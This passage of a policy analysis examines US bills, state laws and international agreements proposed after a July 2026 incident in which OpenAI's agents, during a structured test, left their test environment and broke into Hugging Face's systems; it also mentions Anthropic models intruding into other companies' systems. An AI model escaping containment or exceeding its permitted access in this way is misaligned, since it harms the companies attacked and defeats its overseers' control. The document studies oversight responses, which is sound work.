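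The idea of voluntary standards also predates the break-in. Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and national security on 2 June, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that talks with developers about such standards were already "advanced" by 1 July. The break-in may still have made the companies more willing to sign.

Investigations can impose duties on the companies they target. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure, so the break-in did not cause it. The FTC and congressional committees can compel a company to produce documents, but investigating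 one company cannot change how others must run their tests. Australia's inquiry has the same limit. It can recommend a new duty, but only a legislature or a regulator with delegated power can create one.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can fine a provider that ignores a formal request for information under the act or gives a misleading answer. European legislators created this power in 2024, before the break-in. As with Grok and ChatGPT, the governments that could act quickly used laws they already had.

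California went further in September with two auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both are binding, but more on auditors and the state than on OpenAI, because neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

In Washington, the measure with the most reliable route into law is a clause in the annual defence bill, which the House passed in July by 216 votes to 212. The clause would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for whistleblowers. The programme would cover the Defense Department, though, and Congress was still negotiating the final bill at the start of December.

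### The timing test

The table separates the first text of each measure from what happened to it after the break-in.

| Measure | First public text | Distance from the break-in (11–13 July 2026) | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | February 2025 | 17 months before | Signed in September 2026; some deadlines moved forward |
| Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | 5 weeks before | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
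| AI Incident Reporting Act | 25 June 2026; text dated 23 June | 2 to 3 weeks before | Not law |
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July 2026 | 8 days after | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026, from the June draft | 10 days after | Narrower pre-emption in July; further revision outlined on 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | 10 days after | In committee; sponsor wants a vote before January |
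| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 11 weeks after | Signed, without legal force |

Sources disagree about when the FRONTIER Act, the most important federal bill, was introduced. The legislative database LegiScan, in *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), give 23 July. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives Tuesday, 21 July, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring gives June, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

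If the bill dated from June, it would have preceded the break-in. The firm has probably confused the bill with the draft it came from, though much of the bill was public in June. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June to collect comments, as Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). That draft already required large frontier developers to write plans for managing risks before releasing new models and to report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

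The sponsors then revised the parts on frontier models during a seven-week comment period. *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists narrower pre-emption and sharper rules on audits and reporting as the main changes. OpenAI's admission came two days before the comment period ended, so it could have influenced only the last details. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, a supporter quoted in the same release, says the bill "wasn't a panic bill scribbled over a weekend", and the dates support him.

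The Californian laws are harder to judge. Both bills were seventeen months old when the break-in happened, and both would have lapsed if they had not passed before the legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August. The end of the session alone could explain why they passed that summer. The governor's order to bring forward the deadlines is better evidence of increased urgency, but by then Anthropic's incidents had also become known in California.

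### Bills the break-in prompted and bills it helped

The AI Kill Switch Act is the federal bill that the break-in most plausibly prompted. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring companies to be able to stop their systems, and companies would report certain incidents to the department within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

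Even for Moran and Lieu's bill, the break-in explains the timing better than the idea. California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have required a means of shutdown. Moran had also been working on related legislation, since his AI Incident Reporting Act is dated 23 June. With a second bill under way and the break-in in the news, he and Lieu had good reason to introduce it that week. Drafts or emails from before 16 July, if published, would show how much of the text was already written.

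Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the break-in. His office can hardly have drafted it in response to that day's news, although Hugging Face had reported an intrusion five days earlier. The bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The break-in did not prompt the bill but helped it by giving it publicity.

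The break-in helped the FRONTIER Act in the same way. When the bill was introduced, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". In June she had promoted the draft mainly as a way to avoid fifty different state laws. Now she was also citing secrecy about incidents as a reason for the bill, although its reporting duty did not originate with this incident.

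Several later proposals deal with agents that hack. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of such agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for using agents securely. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). It would require developers to report, among other things, a loss of control over autonomous agents. Crowell & Moring expect more attention to cybersecurity in the next Congress "in light of recent AI agent-enabled cyber breaches". The intrusions seem to have had the most influence on proposals about agents, whose harms had previously been hypothetical.

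### Whether the bills would have covered the break-in

The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that the break-in did most to prompt, might not apply to a repeat of it. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, and one of the two models they used was an unreleased prototype. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents left its boundaries, but OpenAI's lawyers would argue that it had not. Lieu and Moran could amend the bill to cover such a case by changing one sentence.

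The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits the event better because it lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident in its own right, without the death or injury that California's law requires. The bill excludes tests designed to elicit bad behaviour, but only from its separate clause on models that deceive their developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary whose author disclaims legal training, concludes that any escape from a test environment would be reportable. That seems right, but the bill's definitions do not explain what "control" means, so a developer might argue that it had lost control of the test but not of the model.

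Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further still by covering near misses, defined as cases in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or someone else's conduct prevented it. Moran wrote that clause before the Hugging Face break-in, the event that best illustrates it.

Warner's bill would require tests before release, which would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Such a rule could lead companies to run more dangerous tests. It would need an accompanying rule on containment, the norm OpenAI had failed to meet.

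### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The duties in the FRONTIER Act rise with the size of the developer. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
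| Very large frontier | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Let a licensed outside body assess its safety continuously |

The outside assessor is the bill's most ambitious part. Unlike the auditors in the Illinois law, the assessor would judge whether the company's plan itself reduces the danger enough, and would have access to unredacted records at any time. Under the bill, the danger is low enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No one knows how to calculate that for a new model, and two honest assessors could easily disagree.

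An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict or suspend a model, even one the company used only internally. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the company could contest either. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $10 million a day for defying an order.

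The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have justified such an order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so the secretary would have had to find that the same agents might soon do something far worse. The case for this power also rests partly on events in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and then lifted them. In a commentary on the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI criticises the government for improvising a heavy-handed response without due process for the company affected, and urges Congress to legislate instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds only through the Act's own procedure.

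### Attribution, drafts and committees

Attribution has been the easiest of the four conditions for a national statute to meet. The public knew which company was responsible within five days of the first disclosure, and the company itself said so. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports in August. People still disagree about what the break-in implies about future systems, and no investigation of one incident can resolve that.

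Congress also has many drafts, perhaps too many. Supporters of binding rules can choose among the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, Moran's reporting bill, Warner's testing bill, Cantwell's framework and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Each has different sponsors, who want their own to pass. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, by contrast, Congress had one series of bills and one committee with fourteen years of experience with them.

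Responsibility for AI is scattered across House committees, and as a single bill the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its sponsors therefore split it up. In July the Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package, but the part that would bind frontier developers went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and a vote by the full House in December. The AI Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee, where it remained in late November.

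In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. None of the AI bills from the summer had reached the House floor by then. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a select committee on AI in the next Congress, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Moran and two Democrats have founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. It cannot send a bill to the floor, but it could give members a shared account of an incident while attention is still high.

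### The dispute over pre-emption

Pre-emption has held up this legislation as it once held up the oil-spill bills. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A group of 203 state legislators, almost equally divided between the parties, asked Congress on 16 June to remove the clause. They warned that the clause would limit what they could do while the technology was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

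The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could impose no new substantive obligations on developers in these areas. The summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep their laws on how people use AI and on protecting minors, and general laws such as those on fraud.

The bill would give large developers up to a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange an audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. If those laws ended sooner, a law passed partly because of the break-in could leave developers with fewer duties in its first year than they had before.

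Industry's case for one national standard is strongest where state laws conflict. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), noted that some states require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data they would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But that example concerns children's safety, which the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave to the states. On catastrophic risk, three states have passed very similar laws, and no company has shown that it cannot obey all of them.

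The association's chief economist also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131, most of which had nothing to do with frontier safety.

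One can accept that last clause without much faith in the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, agreed at the December debate that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Yet he had proposed a state law on frontier safety because Congress had done nothing. The White House called his bill "unfixable" in a February letter, and the bill died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

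The administration has tried to restrain the states without Congress. Trump's December 2025 order against "onerous" state AI laws set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some state rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replies that neither the president nor the FTC can pre-empt a state law in this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Before the break-in, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, had argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that displacing state laws would require a bipartisan bargain.

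OpenAI's position might make such a bargain easier. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The company had testified for the Illinois law before the break-in, so the incident did not convert it to supporting regulation. Its call weakens the opposition to regulation but leaves the dispute about the states unchanged.

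### Trahan's revision and the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. From January they will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, with a few House seats undecided at the start of December. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. But the question combined two subjects, and voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Some of those polled were surely thinking about electricity bills and not about escaped agents, so the poll is weak evidence that the break-in influenced the election.

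On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. It would replace only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach lawyers call a federal floor. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

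The sequence suggests that the election influenced Trahan's position on pre-emption more than the break-in did. She narrowed the clause in July after weeks of complaints that mostly predated the incident, and abandoned it as a ceiling sixteen days after her party won. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would prefer its own framework to her bargain with Obernolte. The break-in may have contributed indirectly by making voters or legislators more worried about AI, but nobody has measured that effect.

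If federal law set only a floor, someone would have to decide whether a state's law was "more protective", and whether to compare whole statutes or individual clauses. A federal law might, for example, allow more time for incident reports than New York's 72 hours but cover a loss of control that hurt nobody. Companies would also have much less reason to support the bill, because they would take on new federal duties without escaping strict state ones. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, nevertheless says he would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, disclosure and audits.

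Democrats do not have large enough majorities to legislate alone. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats would then need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about thirty in the House. Trump wants one national standard and promised in September never to "stifle" AI, so he seems likely to veto a federal floor that preserves the strictest state laws.

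Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then, in the "lame duck" session between the election and 3 January, when the current Congress ends. There is time in principle, since Congress passed a nearly 500-page overhaul of energy and infrastructure permits in the same session. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). That bill also divided both parties and changed several major environmental laws.

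The permitting package had advantages that the AI bills lack. A Senate committee had approved it in October, its sponsors had spent the following month negotiating amendments, and Trump supported it, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was still in its first committee a week before the House vote on permits. If it lapses, Lieu and Moran will have to reintroduce it in January, which would at least let them extend it to incidents that begin in a test.

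## Conditions for a binding international agreement on AI

Even if Congress passes one of the bills now before it, the law will have little effect on a model that a Chinese company trains and uses in China. Only an agreement between governments could bind developers in both countries. Governments have negotiated one treaty on AI and issued many declarations, but as of early December 2026 none was binding law.

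### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Preparatory work began in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, and no disaster led to it. Governments that join must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

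The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Portfolio, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU had ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state, the convention needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

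Even in force, the convention would not cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. The text excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. One of the models in OpenAI's July test was an unreleased prototype. To bring that test under the convention, a lawyer would have to argue that breaking into a company's computers interfered with human rights, perhaps the privacy of the company's users.

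Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose to apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a 2024 legal commentary in Opinio Juris, warns that the resulting uncertainty could undermine the convention's aim, since private companies do so much of the work on AI.

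In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention would combine real obligation with low precision and little delegation. Its parties would meet to interpret it and monitor how governments apply it, but the meeting would not be a court and could not impose penalties. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that by signing, a government gains a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change its own laws yet. Under international law, however, signatories must avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose.

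### Commitments without legal force

| Commitment | Latest state | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Preliminary report in July 2026, then a report on AI agents | None; it assesses evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | First session in Geneva, July 2026 | None; it is a forum for discussion |
| Summit declarations | Call for talks on a common framework, November 2026 | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Deadline at the end of 2026 | None; it is a petition |
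| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced in September 2026, channel still in preparation in November | None so far |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ten days before the Hugging Face break-in. It warned that governments need evidence to make good rules but may miss their chance if they wait for conclusive proof (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The panel's first thematic report, on AI agents, recommends that governments introduce safeguards before scientists can explain exactly how accidents happen (TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*). Governments, companies, academics and campaigners met at the Dialogue for two days in July 2026 (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid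 warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)).

The international summits on AI have a less consistent record. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) writes that by the Paris summit of 2025 the organisers had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and that many attendees thought the event resembled a trade show. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration.

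Safety was again the main subject at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, held in Barbados on 23 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wants it ready within a year and backed by independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. But the organisers wanted principles and methods that each country could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*).

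More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to ban everywhere, and on a way to enforce the bans. Five weeks before the deadline, Guterres was still asking governments to start talking about a much looser framework, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its target.

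The commitments between the United States and China involve the fewest countries but may matter most. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both a day later in nearly identical words, although it kept the term "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Agreeing to set up a channel does not oblige either government to use it, but in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they were establishing it so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

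The White House had promised another exchange by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Xinhua news agency reported more vaguely that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

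### AI safety norms in the life cycle

Most international AI safety norms are still emerging, but their norm entrepreneurs have unusually good platforms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa both supported the Red Lines call and now co-chair the UN panel. The panel gives them access to every government, but it also limits their advocacy, because governments will trust its assessments less if they regard its leaders as campaigners. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has used his office to promote the subject and says he will recommend it to his successor, who takes over in January 2027.

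Some norm entrepreneurs run the companies that the norms would restrict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called in September for slower development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it. Finnemore and Sikkink's examples include nobody in quite this position. Chesterman is more sceptical, observing that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

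If a norm reaches its tipping point when a third of all states adopt it, an AI norm needs about 65 of the UN's 193 members. Twenty states and the EU have signed the Council of Europe convention. Counting the EU's 27 members as well brings the total to 47, or about 24 per cent of the UN's membership. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, which President Macron promoted at Bridgetown.

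International support for AI safety looks very different depending on how it is counted. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, so in a sense all 193 members have endorsed AI safety. Yet Chesterman cites a UN estimate from the same year that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, and that a hundred had joined none. All members could accept the resolution because it required so little. Jarvis found a similar pattern with the responsibility to protect.

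Which states join an agreement matters far more than how many. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules on frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies. Nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover almost all leading developers, while a treaty ratified by sixty-five other countries could cover none. The makers of advanced chips and chip-making equipment are also critical, particularly those in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Including Taiwan would be difficult because it is not a UN member and cannot join most UN treaties.

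The landmine campaign suggests that willing governments could instead begin without the great powers. They would have some leverage that Canada lacked in 1996. Macron argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to enter markets, and the EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that sell there. A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could also restrict supplies of chips and equipment.

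But many armies could do without landmines. A closer comparison may be the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021 and binds only countries without nuclear weapons. Rules on market access also have the most force when a company wants to sell something, and frontier developers use some of their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. A treaty among middle powers could still define what counts as an AI incident and give the United States and China a text to adopt later, but it could not limit what American and Chinese companies build.

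### Scoring the five conditions

The five conditions for a treaty after a disaster give different results for different rules. The table compares a duty to notify other governments of serious AI incidents with a limit on how capable an AI system anyone may develop.

| Condition | Duty to notify | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|
| Convening body | Partly | No |
| Clear attribution | Yes for the July break-in | Disputed |
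| Cross-border harm | Slight | Expected by some governments |
| Aligned politics | Partly | No |
| Available solutions | Mostly | Partly |

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which in 1986 had engineers, lawyers and recent guidelines, and included both superpowers. The UN's AI panel has scientists but no mandate to draft rules. A network of government AI safety institutes has people who can test models, and Belfield proposes developing it into an International AI Agency, but China was not among its founding members. China wants to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report whose writing group came mostly from Chinese institutions, would put the UN at the centre of international AI governance. The Trump administration has preferred to deal with Beijing directly. Governments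 therefore have many forums, but none that has technical staff and includes both the United States and China.

Chesterman says that major change in international institutions "requires crisis", and gives the IAEA's origins in the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as an example. If he is right, AI will lack a strong convening body until something terrible happens. But the IAEA opened only in 1957, twelve years after the bombings, so an institution prompted by a crisis may come too late to deal with it. A duty to notify would not need such a strong body, since a small office could receive and forward reports.

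Attribution was quick in July because OpenAI identified its own agents. That admission supports a duty to notify, but it doesn't settle whether the agents escaped because they were too capable or because OpenAI ran the test carelessly. Only the first explanation would support a limit on capabilities. Politicians can also ignore clear attribution. In November, Bessent said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their own models had broken into other companies' systems.

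The intrusions of 2026 did little cross-border harm. The incident involving Australia's Medicare portal shows that AI systems can affect another country's public services, but nobody appears to have been physically injured. In this respect AI is closer to ozone depletion in 1987 than to Chernobyl, but scientists agreed much more about the ozone forecasts than they now do about forecasts of losing control of AI.

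The evidence on whether US and Chinese politics are aligned is mixed. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). These positions are compatible with exchanging warnings but hard to reconcile with a joint limit, which would require the United States to stop trying to extend its lead.

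The July break-in may not have prompted the incident channel announced ten weeks later, although the timing and subject fit. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which implies that officials had already begun talking, and neither statement mentions the break-in. The intrusions clearly met the attribution condition and partly met the cross-border harm condition. They gave advocates of a notification duty a good example, but they did not create a convening body or bring American and Chinese interests much closer.

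### Draft treaties and means of verification

Advocates of a limit already have many written proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews those made since 2023, most of which use a threshold of training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Compute is a rough measure of capability, but regulators can estimate it before training starts, whereas they often can't discover what a model can do until afterwards.

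Proposals differ widely on how much training compute should trigger regulation. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10^21 operations, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

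Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-2, from 2019, at about 2 × 10^21 operations, and that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil's rules would therefore have applied even to GPT-2, while Bilge's ban would begin just above GPT-4. American state laws now define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, four times Bilge's limit. A fixed limit becomes more disruptive with each year of delay. Bilge's would have stopped almost nothing when GPT-4 came out, but would now prevent every leading company from training its next large model.

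Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers above a threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Deciding when risks are unacceptable is difficult. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that it is safe. Under present methods, regulators might rarely order a pause if they had to prove danger, and developers might never get permission if they had to prove safety.

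Governments would also need ways to check that others comply with any limit. Belfield would base verification on chips, because frontier training takes huge data centres full of advanced chips and many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment that supplier countries control has between six and 59 manufacturers. He proposes a register of advanced chips, random audits and eventually verification features on the chips themselves. Under his proposal, countries without approved safety rules could not import the chips.

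Inspectors could use random audits to detect missing chips without inspecting every building. Suppose a government moves 1 per cent of its registered chips to a hidden data centre. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the register, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent.

However, the audit can't find chips that were never on the register. Bessent says that China is ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is developing its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign suppliers will know less about how many it has and lose the power to cut off its supply. Inspectors would also have to learn what the registered chips were doing without seeing company secrets. Belfield describes a method that sends a cryptographic puzzle to a chip and measures how quickly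 it answers. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy but doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. He also concedes that his plan would be much less useful if better algorithms or training spread across many sites reduced the need for large data centres.

### What each treaty would need

A duty to notify would need a definition of a serious incident, a deadline, a list of officials who can receive warnings at any hour, and a rule on secrecy. Drafters could borrow much of this. The 1986 nuclear convention supplies a structure, the OECD has a common format for incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act treats loss of control as an incident even when nobody is hurt. The Council of Europe convention lets governments add further agreements to it, but a separate treaty would probably be easier, because China has not signed the convention and the convention's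 exemptions for defence and research would have to change.

The proposal resembles the 1986 agreement in several ways. The duty would apply after an incident, so it would not restrict what anyone builds. Governments would have similar recent guidelines to work from. They could make the duty optional for military incidents, as they did for nuclear weapons, and let the treaty enter into force after only a few ratifications. Exchanging lessons from serious incidents was also among the aims at Bridgetown, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), so the idea has support outside the two leading countries.

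The governments that agreed in 1986 to report nuclear accidents owned or licensed every reactor they had to report on. The United States, by contrast, has no general federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents, so the government could promise to share only what it happened to know. A treaty that required more would depend on a law like the FRONTIER Act. AI incidents are also easier to conceal. Swedish workers could detect Soviet fallout with their own instruments, whereas Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but could not tell who. A government might hide a similar intrusion for years.

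It would also be hard to define which incidents the agreement covers. The nuclear convention covers accidents that could affect another country. An agent on the open internet could reach computers almost anywhere, so the same test might cover thousands of minor events. If drafters required actual harm, they would exclude near misses that other governments could learn from. A reasonable compromise would be to cover any loss of control over a frontier model outside its developer's network, and to keep technical details confidential until the victims had repaired the flaw.

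A limit on development would need nearly all of this and much more. Governments would have to agree on the threshold and revise it as algorithms improved. They would need inspectors in data centres and some penalty for cheating. They would also have to offer something to poorer countries, which fear that a limit would preserve the lead of others. Countries start from unequal positions. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures presented at Bridgetown.

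In November the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that includes a call for a similar international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The resolution is not binding, and the Parliament cannot negotiate treaties itself. A drawback of this model is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked the rest to do without them. Belfield's chip agreement is meant to make a similar bargain acceptable by offering access to technology in return for supervision.

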